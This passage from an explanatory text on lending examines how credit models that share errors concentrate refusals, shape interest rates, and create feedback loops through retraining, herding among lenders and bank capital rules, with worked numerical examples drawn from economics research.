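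The table assumes that all good applicants are equally good. If instead half of them are borderline cases whom each lender refuses 20% of the time, and no lender refuses the other half, each lender still refuses 10% of good applicants overall. But all five now refuse 0.016% of them, 16 times the figure in the table, even if their errors are independent. Estimating ρ from joint refusals therefore overstates it unless the estimate allows for differences in true quality.

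A further trap is that a correlation between yes-or-no decisions is a different number from ρ. Gradwohl, Shapira and Tenneholtz (2025), in *Fairness under Competition*, give the formula for two lenders that wrongly refuse a share β₁ and β₂ of good applicants:

P(both refuse) = β₁β₂ + r × √(β₁(1 − β₁)) × √(β₂(1 − β₂))

Here r is the correlation between the lenders' decisions, and ρ is the correlation between their models' errors. If each lender refuses 10% of good applicants and ρ is 0.5, both refuse the same 3.2% of good applicants, and r is only about 0.25. Mistaking r for ρ would therefore make the models seem much less alike than they are.

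Gradwohl and colleagues use the formula to show that two lenders can each be fair while the market is not. In their example, each lender has plenty of its own data on one group of borrowers but too little on another, so both buy the same model for the second group. If every model refuses 10% of good applicants, each lender treats the groups equally, but 1% of good applicants in the first group get no offer from either lender, compared with 10% in the second. In experiments with Lending Club data, adjusting each lender's model to treat groups more equally often widened the gap between groups in who received at least one offer.

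### Why a better shared algorithm can lead to worse decisions

So far, sharing has concentrated mistakes on fewer people without increasing the total number of mistakes. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove that sharing an algorithm can also lower the average quality of decisions, even when that algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces. Their model describes firms hiring workers, but they intend it to cover screening in general, including loans.

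In lending terms, suppose two lenders can each fund one loan. Each ranks the applicants using either its own assessment or an algorithm available to both. The lenders' own assessments have independent errors, but the algorithm gives both lenders the same ranking. The lenders choose in random order, and each funds its highest-ranked applicant still available.

Suppose there are three applicants, who would bring profits of 10, 5 and 0. For the errors, take the Mallows model, in which every pair of applicants in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. Let that factor be 2 for the lenders' own rankings and 2.2 for the algorithm, so that they put the best applicant first 57% and 60% of the time. One lender's expected profit is then:

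| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Lender uses its own ranking | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Lender uses the algorithm | 6.41 | 6.19 |

A lender earns more with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both lenders adopt it. Each then earns 6.19, less than the 6.21 each would have earned if neither had used it.

The loss comes from the lender that chooses second. If it shares its rival's ranking, it gets that ranking's runner-up. If it has a ranking of its own, it gets a fresh opinion. Kleinberg and Raghavan state the condition under which the fresh opinion is better:

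E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0

Here π and σ are independent rankings of equal accuracy, and π₁ and π₂ are the true values of the applicants that π ranks first and second. The condition means that when the two rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is still better, on average, than its second choice. The proof also requires that a lender choosing second does better when the first lender is less accurate, because a less accurate lender leaves better applicants behind.

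Suppose a lender's rival uses the algorithm. If the algorithm is only as accurate as the lender's own ranking, the lender prefers its own because an independent opinion is valuable. If the algorithm is nearly perfect, the lender prefers the algorithm. At some level of accuracy in between, the lender earns the same either way. But it would earn more if both lenders used their own rankings, because the rival would then leave it better applicants. Both lenders would therefore be better off without the algorithm. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate still, each lender strictly prefers to adopt it, but both still earn less than they would if neither used it.

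The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's numerical examples are mostly small. With three firms and four candidates, adopting the algorithm lowers each firm's average result from 0.552 to 0.551. In another example, with normally distributed errors, the loss is about 4%, but the candidates' values are centred on zero, which makes percentage losses look large. Kleinberg and Raghavan can also construct cases in which the total result turns from positive to negative.

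The loss occurs only when the algorithm is slightly better than the methods it replaces. A much better algorithm benefits everyone even if everyone uses it. The effect of sharing a ranking also depends on the kind of error. In the Plackett-Luce model, another standard model of rankings, sharing makes no difference, and with some error distributions and 15 candidates, a firm does better by using the same ranking as its rival.

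Lenders may have good reasons to share screening methods. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Competition and Selection in Credit Markets* argues that lenders waste money by developing methods separately, since the cost of one method can be spread over many loans, and that pooling their efforts could produce better screening for less money. If pooled data made a shared model much more accurate, Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem would not be an objection to using it.

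Their model also fits lending imperfectly. A bank can fund every applicant above its threshold, and a borrower can have several lenders, so a bank doesn't usually have to settle for its second choice because a rival has lent to its first. The loss is more likely where lenders compete for a few good borrowers, as they might for large companies.

### How refusals change the next lender's applicants

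An applicant whom one lender refuses will often try another, which may know about the refusal. Eccles and Siciliani (2022) argue that the level of detail in credit registers can affect competition between lenders, consumer welfare and lenders' incentives to invest in new screening methods. But even when a lender has no record of earlier refusals, those refusals affect who applies to it.

Farboodi, Kondor and Kurlat (2026), in *Credit Markets with New Screening Technologies*, study this effect in a model published in October 2026. What appears to be an earlier version, *Equilibrium Spillover of Big Data* (Farboodi, Kondor and Kurlat, July 2025), sets out the mechanics. Borrowers are either good, and repay, or bad, and default. Each also has an opacity, ω, between 0 and 1, which measures how hard the borrower is to assess. Lenders pay for a level of precision, α, also between 0 and 1. A lender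 recognises

- a good borrower if ω < β + α(1 − β)
- a bad borrower if ω < (1 − β) + αβ

where β sets the balance between approving bad borrowers and refusing good ones. Errors in this model are nested, meaning that less precise lenders make every mistake that a more precise lender makes, and others besides.

Suppose there are 900 good and 100 bad borrowers, each group is spread evenly over all levels of opacity, and β is 0.75. Borrowers first apply to the cheapest lender, which has a precision of 0.2, so it recognises good borrowers with an opacity below 0.8 and bad ones below 0.4. It approves 720 good borrowers and 60 bad ones. The 180 good and 40 bad borrowers it refuses then apply elsewhere. Bad borrowers make up 18% of this group, up from 10% of the original pool. Economists call this effect a "pool externality" (Nordqvist, 2026, *Lending models that make similar mistakes can reshape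 borrowing costs*).

A lender with a precision of 0.6 recognises half of the remaining good borrowers and approves those 90. It approves none of the 40 bad ones, because the bad borrowers who could have fooled it already got loans from the cheaper lender. That leaves 90 good and 40 bad borrowers, and a third lender can lend to all of them without screening if it charges enough.

A lender's profit on each unit it lends is

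γ(1 + r) − 1 − C

where γ is the share of its borrowers who are good, r is the interest rate and C is the cost of screening. Suppose competition holds this profit at 2%, and that basic screening costs 1% of the loan and precise screening 10%. The three lenders must then charge very different rates:

| Segment | Good borrowers among those approved | Screening cost | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
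| Basic screening | 92% | 1% | 11.6% |
| Precise screening | 100% | 10% | 12% |
| No screening | 69% | 0% | 47% |

The full model has the same three segments, but with many levels of precision. In the middle segment, borrowers who are harder to assess pay higher rates, up to the point where lending without screening is just as profitable. Farboodi and colleagues compare the segments to traditional banks, high-tech lenders and loan sharks. An honest borrower who is hard to assess borrows from the least skilled lender at the highest rate.

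If errors are independent, opacity no longer matters, because a borrower who confuses one lender is no more likely than anyone else to confuse the next. In the 2025 version, a market with independent errors has no low-rate segment where borrowers of differing opacity pay the same rate, and no unscreened segment at the top of the rate range. Rates rise smoothly, and the most precise lenders charge the highest rates.

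The numerical example also shows why independent errors can mean higher rates at a given level of skill. If the precise lender makes errors as often as before but independently of the cheaper lender, it approves 162 good borrowers and 12 bad ones from the 220 whom the cheaper lender refused. Because of the bad loans, it must charge about 20% instead of 12%, but it misses only 18 good borrowers, compared with 90 when errors were nested.

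Correlated errors can therefore lower the rate at a given level of skill while leaving more good borrowers for the most expensive lenders. According to Nordqvist, the October 2026 version finds that the average borrower may pay more as a result. In an invented example, 80% of borrowers pay 8% and the rest pay 20%, so the average rate is 10.4%. If both rates fall by one point but the share paying the higher rate grows to 40%, the average rises to 11.8%.

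This result on average rates appears to be new, since the comparison with independent errors in the main text of the 2025 version is about market structure. The conclusion about data sharing also seems more cautious. According to the 2025 abstract, mandatory data sharing does not help underserved borrowers and increases inequality in access to credit, although some examples in that version support this and others contradict it. In Nordqvist's account of the new version, the borrowers who pay most can gain or lose from data sharing.

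In several cases, better screening helps good borrowers who depend on unscreened loans. AI may make it cheaper to assess the most opaque borrowers. New lenders then take some of these good borrowers, and the lenders who don't screen have to cut their rates to attract customers. A limited form of open banking, in which customers can have their bank share their data with other lenders, can help the same people less obviously. If it reduces only the cost of very basic screening, it attracts new lenders who are easily fooled and take on many opaque bad borrowers, which leaves a better pool for the expensive lenders.

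Wider data sharing can do the opposite if it makes the new lenders skilled enough to take mostly good borrowers, because the remaining pool then gets worse and the highest rates rise. These cases from Farboodi and colleagues describe the short run, when existing lenders can change their interest rates but not their screening technology. *The (Mis)use of Information in Decentralised Markets* (2025) similarly finds that, in markets generally, better information for every participant can reduce the total gains from trade.

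The model supports the link from shared errors to shared decisions and prices only in theory, and it assumes a special kind of correlation called nested errors. Two lenders with equal precision make identical mistakes, and a less precise lender never recognises a good borrower whom a more precise lender misses. In practice, a small local bank might recognise a shopkeeper as a good borrower when a national lender with a more sophisticated model does not. The more often that happens, the less sharply the market should divide. In the five-lender example, shared errors could leave a good applicant without a loan, whereas in this model every good borrower eventually gets one and the harm comes from the price of the loan.

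### Why competitors might choose similar models

Lenders could have correlated models by accident, through a common vendor or data source. Jo and colleagues show that competing firms may also have a reason to want them. In their theory, two firms sell the same product, and each uses a model to decide whether to offer a customer the full price or a discount. A firm that asks for the full price while its rival offers the discount will probably lose the sale, and this happens less often if their models make the same mistakes.

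The benefit depends on how readily customers switch. Let σ be the chance that a customer who is willing to pay the full price buys from the more expensive firm when the other offers a discount. Let θ be the share of customers willing to pay the full price, and R the profit at full price divided by the profit at the discount. For a given accuracy, firms prefer correlated models if

σ < (Rθ − 1) / (2θ(R − 1))

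With θ = 0.75 and R = 3, the limit is about 0.42. Firms favor correlation more when customers compare prices carefully, because undercutting is then a greater threat. Higher correlation always leaves customers worse off, because a customer whom one firm misjudges is less likely to get the discount from the other.

Firms may even give up accuracy to decide alike. Suppose σ is 0.1 and the profit on a discounted sale is 1. If both firms use the same model, which is right 60% of the time, each earns 0.90 per customer. If they use independent models that are right 70% of the time, each earns 0.89. Jo and colleagues say that firms would give up a model with 72% accuracy, though their payoffs imply a break-even point of about 71%. In their census experiment, too, both firms sometimes earned more with logistic regressions than with random forests, which were more accurate. But it is also stable for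 both firms to keep the better, independent models, so one firm might have to switch to a worse model at its own expense and hope that its rival followed.

Some of this carries over to the interest rates that lenders offer reliable borrowers. A lender that overestimates a borrower's risk and offers 15% will probably lose the loan to a rival that offers 10%, unless the rival makes the same mistake. But a sale at a given price always earns the same profit in the pricing model, whereas a loan can lose most of its principal, so a less accurate credit model costs a lender much more. If a repaid loan earns 5 and a default costs 45, as in the earlier example, one extra bad loan cancels the profit on nine good ones.

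Another difference favours correlation. A lender whose errors are independent tends to win the borrowers whose risk it has underestimated and its rival has not, a problem economists call the winner's curse. Lenders with identical errors avoid it, because neither can end up with borrowers the other has rightly refused. Which effect is stronger would depend on the cost of defaults and on how carefully borrowers shop around. Jo and colleagues limit their conclusions to algorithmic pricing and offer no evidence that any lender has chosen a weaker model to match a rival.

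## How lending decisions change the signals the next model learns from

The calculations so far assumed that each lender scores its applicants once. In practice, lenders rescore the same people as their debts change and periodically retrain their models on newer loans. Both practices allow earlier lending decisions to influence later ones. No study appears to have followed a credit model through several rounds of retraining on a real lending network, so the evidence for this feedback loop comes from theory, simulations and the behaviour of human lenders.

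### Once round the loop

Borrowers 1 and 3 in the small lending network of the first section have three lenders and one lender. Assume that they are equally good, and that lender D's model uses nothing but degree:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −1.6 − 0.5 × degree

1. Degree raises the score. The model gives borrower 1 a PD of 4.3% and borrower 3 a PD of 10.9%.
2. The score brings a loan. With a threshold of 10%, D lends to borrower 1 and refuses borrower 3.
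3. The loan raises degree. Borrower 1 now has four lenders, and the same model cuts its PD to 2.7%.
4. The next model trains on the result. D's new file has one more loan to a well-connected borrower and none to borrower 3.

The first three steps need no retraining, because the input changes as soon as D lends. The fourth step is less certain. If D trains its next model to reproduce past approvals, the weight on degree will grow, since well-connected borrowers got the loans. But if D trains on repayment and the two kinds of borrower are equally likely to repay, the weight should shrink towards zero. The loop can persist under training on repayment only if the loans themselves change who repays or if D can't observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, both of which can happen.

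Lending decisions affect who defaults because many firms pay off an old loan by taking out a new one. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 firms with one lender each, 40 (4%) would default this year in any case. But every lender's model gives each firm a 14% probability of default, so the lenders refuse them all new credit. Another 100 firms are sound but can't repay a loan falling due without a new one, so they default too. The data now show 140 defaults, exactly the 14% that the models predicted, so a validation team that compared predictions with outcomes would find nothing wrong.

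This downward loop depends on the lenders withdrawing together, because one lender willing to refinance the 100 firms would have exposed the error. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) describe a version in which a bank that estimates a high risk of default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

### How luck becomes a lead

Lending in proportion to degree can leave two identical borrowers with different numbers of loans, even if nobody defaults and nobody retrains a model. If borrowers X and Y start with one loan each, and each new loan goes to one of them with a probability equal to that borrower's share of the loans so far, the process is a Pólya urn.

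X and Y are equally likely to get the first new loan. If X gets it, X holds two of the three loans and has a 2/3 chance of getting the next. The probability that X gets both new loans is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The same is true for Y, so the probability that they get one each is also 1/3. If each loan were assigned by an independent coin toss, the probability of an even split would be 1/2.

After n new loans, X is equally likely to have received any number of them from 0 to n. Any particular order in which X gets a of the loans and Y gets the other b has probability a! × b! / (n + 1)!, the product of the probabilities at each step. There are n! / (a! × b!) such orders, so the probability that X gets exactly a loans is 1/(n + 1), whatever a is.

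In the long run, X's share of the loans is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%, so there is a 40% chance that either X or Y ends up with more than 80%. The shares eventually settle, because one more loan hardly changes them once there are a thousand. An outsider who saw X with a steady 85% of the loans could easily mistake this for a difference in quality between X and Y.

The early loans skew the final split the most. If X and Y start with ten loans each, the chance that either ends up with more than 80% of the loans falls to about 0.3%. Luck therefore matters most for borrowers with short histories, the group for whom Muñoz Cancino found network signals most useful.

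### When many loans count against a borrower

The urn model's outcome depends on whether lenders count a borrower's degree, or number of loans, for or against them. Many lenders see existing loans as a burden, and in Liu and colleagues' Bondora regression, more previous loans were associated with more default. Under a reversed rule, each new loan goes to X with a probability equal to Y's share. If X has three loans and Y has one, Y then has a 75% chance of getting the next. Over time, any lead shrinks and both shares settle at 50%.

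The same input can thus concentrate credit or spread it. A flexible model may do both. For example, if the PD falls with each of the first four lenders and rises with each one after that, the loop would stop once a borrower had about four lenders.

Damping can overshoot if lenders all react at once and only when they retrain. Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme example that is easily adapted to lending. If a group's predicted probability of default is below 50%, lenders lend so freely that the whole group becomes overindebted and defaults, while at 50% or above they are so careful that everyone repays. Each new model is trained on the results of the last and predicts the opposite, so the market alternates indefinitely between excessive and very cautious lending.

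### Repayment and exit

An urn never loses a loan, but a lending network does. In the model that Chen and colleagues built for Renrendai, r nodes (borrowers or lenders) arrive for every node that leaves. The exponent γ, which sets how fast the share of nodes falls as degree rises, depends on r:

γ = (3r − 1) / (r − 1) = 3 + 2 / (r − 1)

Here r must be above 1. Without exits, γ would be 3, the usual result for preferential attachment. Exits push it up, which makes very well-connected nodes rarer:

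| Arrivals per exit (r) | γ | Chance that a node survives while the network quadruples | Nodes with 100 links for every 100,000 with 10 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7 | 6% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 5 | 25% | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 50% | 10 |
| 11 | 3.2 | 87% | 63 |
| No exits | 3 | 100% | 100 |

Chen and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their assumptions. The third column shows why. A surviving node doubles its links on average while the network quadruples, however many others leave. Exit removes most nodes before they can collect many links, but it doesn't slow the leaders down.

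It is doubtful how far this protects a real market, because the exponent measured on Renrendai was too low to fit the model. Some of the mismatch may come from the measurement. Chen and colleagues fitted a line with no constant term, which forces the predicted share of nodes with a single link to 100%, although the average node had about 44 links in 2014. The exponent also rose every year, from an average of 1.17 in 2011 to 1.88 in 2014, so the network had probably not reached the steady state that the theory describes.

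The model also removes nodes at random. A popular borrower who can always refinance may stay longer than an unpopular one and so keep their lead. Exit erases a lead only if the score counts only open loans, because a credit file that includes past loans preserves the advantage after the borrower has repaid.

### The loans nobody makes

A lender finds out whether someone repays only by lending to them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2025) studies it as "censored feedback".

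It makes some errors last much longer than others. If a model wrongly rates well-connected borrowers as safe, the lender approves them, sees the defaults and corrects the model, at some cost. If it wrongly rates borrowers with a single lender as risky, the lender refuses them and learns nothing. (The 1,000 firms in the earlier example did produce labels, because they already had loans, but the labels were misleading.)

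Herding makes it harder for lenders to learn from the good applicants they refuse. When five lenders make independent errors, nearly every good applicant gets a loan somewhere. A credit bureau then records the repayment, and the lenders that refused can learn from it. When all five make the same error, the applicant gets no loan, and the bureau has no repayment record that would have helped correct the error.

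Yang and colleagues prove that a lender who learns only from approved applicants can end up with a lasting bias and a threshold that is too high. In one example, good applicants have an average score of 60 and bad ones an average of 50, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. If the two groups are equally large and both kinds of mistake cost the same, the best threshold is 55. But among applicants above 55, the good ones average 65.1 and the bad ones 61.4. A lender who mistakes these for the averages of all applicants will move the threshold to about 63. The share of good applicants it refuses will then rise from 31% to 63%, and the next round of data will be even more lopsided.

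Logistic regression avoids this problem because it estimates the default rate at each score, and refusing everyone below 55 doesn't change the default rate at 60. But it gets no data from below 55, so it can't correct a mistake about the people there. It can also go wrong above 55 if loan officers pick applicants using information the model lacks.

A lender can correct this problem by lending to some people whom the model would refuse. Yang and colleagues propose approving a few randomly chosen applicants just below the threshold, with a lower limit that excludes the riskiest. They prove that the estimates then converge to the true values if the scores have a single-peaked distribution and a few other conditions hold. A lender can also offer these applicants a small loan first, which costs less, but the lender learns more slowly because someone who repays a small loan may still default on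 a large one.

Such experiments can be cheap. Suppose the lender from the first section, which earns 5 on a repaid loan of 100 and loses 45 on a default, lends to an applicant with an estimated PD of 14% and a true PD of 4%. The lender expects to lose 2 on average, but at the true PD the loan earns 3 on average. The lender can't know this in advance, and if a bureau shares the result, rivals can learn from it without making the loan themselves, so each lender may prefer to wait for another to experiment first.

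### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it predicts. Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that fit a fixed set of data best. In their framework the data depend on the model in use, and retraining repeats one step:

θ(next) = the parameters that best fit the data produced under θ(now)

A model is stable if retraining on the data its lending decisions produce returns the same model. The paper's biased-coin example can illustrate this if heads stands for default and X is 1 for borrowers with few lenders and −1 for borrowers with many.

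- predicted PD = 1/2 + θX
- actual PD = 1/2 + μX + εθX

Here μ is the real difference between the groups and ε is the strength of the feedback from prediction to outcome. Each retraining sets θ to μ + ε × (the old θ). With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, a first model trained on data without feedback has θ = 0.1. The next two models have θ = 0.13 and θ = 0.139, and with further retraining θ approaches μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.143.

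Without any model, 60% of the poorly connected borrowers and 40% of the well-connected ones would default. These rates are far too high for real loans because the example was adapted from a coin flip. At the stable point, the rates are 64.3% and 35.7%. The model is perfectly calibrated because it predicts both rates exactly, but the feedback still accounts for 30% of the gap between the groups.

Choosing the model with the smallest error wouldn't help the borrowers. Once the feedback is taken into account, squared error is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25. That model exaggerates the risk of poorly connected borrowers, predicting a PD of 75% when 67.5% of them default. Its average error is still smaller than the stable model's because the feedback makes outcomes more extreme and so easier to predict.

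The example also suggests why sharing a model matters. Suppose each of five lenders alone produces feedback of ε = 0.06, and the effects add up when all five use the same model. One lender alone would widen the gap between the groups by about 6%. All five together would have an ε of 0.3 and widen it by 43%, more than five times as much, because each round of feedback adds to the next.

For models in general, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

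ε < γ / β

Here ε is the most the data can shift, on a standard measure of distance between distributions, per unit of change in the parameters. The other two numbers describe the loss function, which penalises errors. γ (unrelated to the network exponent above) measures how sharply the function curves upward around its minimum, and β is the most its slope can change per unit of change in the parameters or the data. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.3, five rounds remove more than 99% of the distance.

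For each condition, Perdomo and colleagues construct a case in which retraining can't settle if that condition is dropped. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, likewise says that there is no guarantee if any of them fails. Logistic regression can meet the conditions on the loss if the lender adds a penalty for large weights, but the boosted trees and neural networks used in modern credit scoring generally don't. They may still settle under retraining, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

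Retraining can be steadier when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that this approach converges for a broader class of problems than using only the latest data, and it converged faster in the paper's tests. A lender that trains on several years of loans already does something similar.

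But a lender has little assurance that its model is good just because retraining has stopped changing it. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which the only stable model is the worst possible one when each model is judged on the data it produces. In these problems, retraining converges to that model if ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β.

Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a credit market using the records of 18,357 people, 45% of whom had defaulted. Applicants could adjust three of the ten inputs to improve their scores: their number of open credit lines, how much of their credit they used, and their number of real estate loans. A repeatedly retrained logistic regression settled within a few rounds when the inputs were hard to change, but did not settle when they were easy to change. When the model was instead adjusted in small steps, it settled in some cases even though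 none met the theoretical condition for settling, so that condition is stricter than necessary. The number of credit lines is close to a borrower's degree in a lending network, but in this simulation it was changed by borrowers rather than lenders. The simulation also held defaults fixed, so it tests how a signal shifts but not whether refusing someone credit can cause them to default.

### A loop that makes scores better

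Feedback through a network can also correct errors. In *Credit Scoring by Incorporating Dynamic Networked Information* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a lender publishes scores, and clients then form financial ties with people whose published scores are close to their own true quality. The lender looks at the new ties and moves each client's score towards those of the client's neighbours:

new score = old score + V / (1 + nV) × (sum of the gaps between the neighbours' scores and the old score)

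V is the variance that represents the lender's uncertainty about the old score, and n is the number of neighbours. Suppose a client has a score of 6, a variance of 1 and four neighbours who all score 8. The four gaps of 2 points add up to 8, so the client's score rises by 1/5 × 8 = 1.6, to 7.6, and the variance falls from 1 to 0.2. In a simulation with 50 clients, mid-range scores came close to the true values within a few rounds. Scores ended up too high for low-quality clients and too low for high-quality ones, because clients at either end of the range have most of their neighbours on the side nearer the middle.

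This loop works because clients know their own quality and reveal it when they choose partners, so each round of ties adds new information. A loan that a bank makes because other banks have lent adds much less information. Li and colleagues also warn that clients with high scores might avoid people with low scores to protect their own. Ties would then reflect the scoring system more than clients' quality.

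### Copying among human lenders

Lenders can fall into this kind of loop without any model. Suppose several lenders consider the same applicant in turn. Each has private evidence that is right 70% of the time and can see the earlier decisions. Good and bad applicants are equally common, both mistakes cost the same, and a lender follows its own evidence when the total is evenly balanced. If the first two lenders refuse, the third should refuse even if its own evidence is favourable, because it can infer that the other two had unfavourable evidence. The fourth lender therefore learns nothing from the third's refusal and is in the same position, as is every lender after it.

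Economists call this an informational cascade. Copying is rational for the third lender because it lowers that lender's error rate from 30% to about 22%, but it harms good applicants. Five lenders deciding independently would all refuse a good applicant 0.24% of the time. In the cascade, all five refuse 9% of the time, because the last three follow whenever the first two refuse.

Zhang and Liu (2012), in *Rational Herding in Microloan Markets*, trace the theory of herding to two papers from 1992. They also cite evidence that patients waiting for a kidney were more likely to turn one down after seeing that others had. They studied 49,693 loan requests on Prosper from 2006 to 2008. Each request stayed open for a week, and lenders could see how much others had offered. Only 12.3% of the requests were fully funded.

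Loan requests that have already drawn money can attract more for reasons other than lenders copying one another. A borrower may have an appealing photograph, and lenders may prefer a nearly funded request because it is more likely to become a loan. To account for this, Zhang and Liu compared each request with itself on different days and adjusted for how much money it still needed. After these adjustments, an extra $1,000 on one day was associated with another $256 the next. If that rate continued from the first day to the seventh, the $1,000 would grow to $3,926. This calculation uses past data, not an experiment, and assumes that nothing else about a request's appeal changed during the week.

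Lenders did not seem to copy each other blindly. A sensible lender should be more impressed by $1,000 already lent to a borrower with a poor credit grade than by $1,000 lent to one with a good grade, because the earlier lenders must have seen something to outweigh the poor grade. The data fit this idea. By the end of the week, an extra $1,000 in funding had grown to $6,272 for risky borrowers and $2,253 for others. Endorsements from friends, which offer an obvious reason for a loan's popularity, weakened the effect. Well-funded loans were also less likely to default, so in this market a loan's popularity was a useful signal of its risk.

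Freedman and Jin found less favorable results on the same site in nearly the same years. They used 293,808 loan requests and followed the 25,008 resulting loans for three years. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between borrowers with and without each social tie, after allowing for their other recorded characteristics. Overall, 8.5% of requests were funded.

| Social tie | Chance of funding | Interest rate | Late or in default | Yearly return to lenders |
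|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of a borrower group | +0.2 | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.8 |
| Friend's endorsement without money | +0.1 | +0.1 | higher | −0.8 |
| Friend's endorsement with money | +3.4 | −0.6 | −4.1 | +6.0 |

Lenders on Prosper favored group members, even though membership was a bad sign. It was a bad sign partly because Prosper paid group leaders about $12 for each member's loan, which encouraged them to recruit borrowers without vetting them. After Prosper stopped the payments in September 2007, loans to group members defaulted less and earned more. Lenders also favored borrowers whose friends put in money, but not by enough, so those loans still earned six percentage points more.

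Lenders learned from their own bad loans and from those of other members of their groups. Lenders whose early loans to group members fell behind put less into such loans later, and their new loans had higher expected returns. They could correct this kind of error because lenders had funded the loans and could see what happened to them, but nobody could learn in the same way from requests that went unfunded.

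Together, the two studies suggest that copying on Prosper was rational where earlier lenders had staked their own money on separate evidence, and a mistake where a tie put no money at risk or earned someone a fee. Degree in a lending network looks like the better kind of signal because every link is a loan that put someone's money at risk, but its value depends on the lenders having judged for themselves. Zhang and Liu found that a given sum attracted less new money when it came from more bidders, which is consistent with lenders suspecting that some of those bidders were followers. A scoring model that gives every extra lender the same weight counts a fifth lender that merely followed the other four as new evidence.

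## How correlated lending decisions turn into system-wide losses

Every lender loses money on some loans, and a profitable one charges its other borrowers enough to cover those losses. When many lenders make the same mistake, these routine losses can grow into a problem for the whole financial system. The lenders may underprice the same risk and lose money in the same year. They may all withdraw credit from the same firms, some of which then default because they can't borrow. And if the lenders' models use network signals, one borrower's default can lower the scores of borrowers linked to it, who then lose credit too.

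### Underpricing the same risk

Banks cover an average year's losses out of interest and provisions. They hold capital, mainly shareholders' money, to survive bad years. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains how international rules estimate the losses of a very bad year. The method starts from a model by Robert Merton, in which a borrower defaults if its assets are worth less than it owes at the end of the year. Oldrich Vasicek extended the model to a large number of borrowers, whose assets depend partly on the economy and partly on their own luck:

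change in assets = √R × M + √(1 − R) × Z

M is the state of the economy, which is the same for everyone, and Z is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a standard normal distribution, and R is the correlation between any two borrowers' assets. A borrower defaults if the result falls below G(PD), the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability PD. For a PD of 2%, that value is −2.05. If the economy is m standard deviations worse than average, the share of borrowers who default is

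Φ((G(PD) + √R × m) / √(1 − R))

The calculation is the same as in the five-lender example, but the economy replaces the shared error and defaults replace refusals. The capital rules set m at 3.09, which represents an economy so bad that it occurs in one year in a thousand, and set R at 0.15 for home mortgages. With a PD of 2%, (−2.054 + 0.387 × 3.09) / 0.922 = −0.93, so the default rate is Φ(−0.93), or 17.6%. The table converts the default rates into money for the lender from the first section, which loses 45 on each defaulted loan of 100.

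| True PD | Default rate in a one-in-a-thousand year | Loss per 100 lent in that year | Loss in an average year | Capital needed for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17.6% | 7.9 | 0.9 | 7.0 |
| 4% | 27.4% | 12.3 | 1.8 | 10.5 |

Suppose the bank's model predicts a 2% probability of default for borrowers whose true probability is 4%. The bank sets aside 7.9 per 100 lent but loses 12.3 in the one-in-a-thousand year. Losses now exhaust the 7.9 about once in 95 years. The bank may also be slow to notice the error, because the default rate is at or below the predicted 2% in about 36% of years. A few years with very high default rates pull the average up to 4%.

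Many large banks use their own models to estimate the probabilities of default (PDs) for this formula. If a model underestimates a loan's PD, the bank therefore charges too little for the loan and holds too little capital against it.

### Why the mistake does not average out

A larger loan book averages out chance variation in defaults, but it doesn't correct a wrong estimate of the probability of default. If 100 borrowers each have a 2% probability of default and default independently, the default rate typically differs from 2% by 1.4 percentage points. With 10,000 borrowers, it differs by only 0.14 points. But if the lender estimates 2% and the true probability is 4%, adding loans only brings the default rate closer to 4%.

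More lenders help only if their mistakes differ. Suppose each lender's estimate for its whole loan book is typically off by σ. The average of N lenders' estimates is then typically off by

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

where ρ is the correlation between the lenders' errors. (R, by contrast, measures how far borrowers' fortunes move together.) With σ at one percentage point, the typical error of the average is:

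| Number of lenders | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

These errors concern whole loan books. Lenders can also share errors about individual borrowers, too high for some and too low for others, and much of that cancels within each book. (Some remains, because lenders approve more of the people whose risk they underestimate.) Large losses at many banks require an error that runs the same way across a whole class of borrowers:

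| | One lender makes the error | Every lender makes the error |
|---|---|---|
| It varies from borrower to borrower | Mostly cancels within the lender's book | Mostly cancels within each book, but the same people get refused everywhere |
| It runs one way for a whole class | That lender loses money, and others can take over its good customers | All the lenders lose money in the same years |

If models treat having many connections in the lending network as a stronger sign of creditworthiness than it is, they underestimate the risk of all well-connected borrowers at once.

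Independent errors also cause losses, through the winner's curse. With five lenders and independent, normally distributed errors, the lowest risk estimate, which tends to win the loan, is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the truth. This underpricing occurs in good years and bad, so lenders can learn to charge for it. An error that every lender makes about the same class of borrowers is harder to spot, because each lender sees its rivals report the same healthy results until a bad year.

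The capital formula does not depend on what other banks do. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision wanted the capital for a loan to depend on that loan alone, because considering the rest of the portfolio would have been too complex for most banks and supervisors. A loan with an estimated 2% probability of default therefore needs the same capital whether the estimate comes from a bank's own model or from one that all its rivals use.

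### The 620 threshold and the mortgage models that failed

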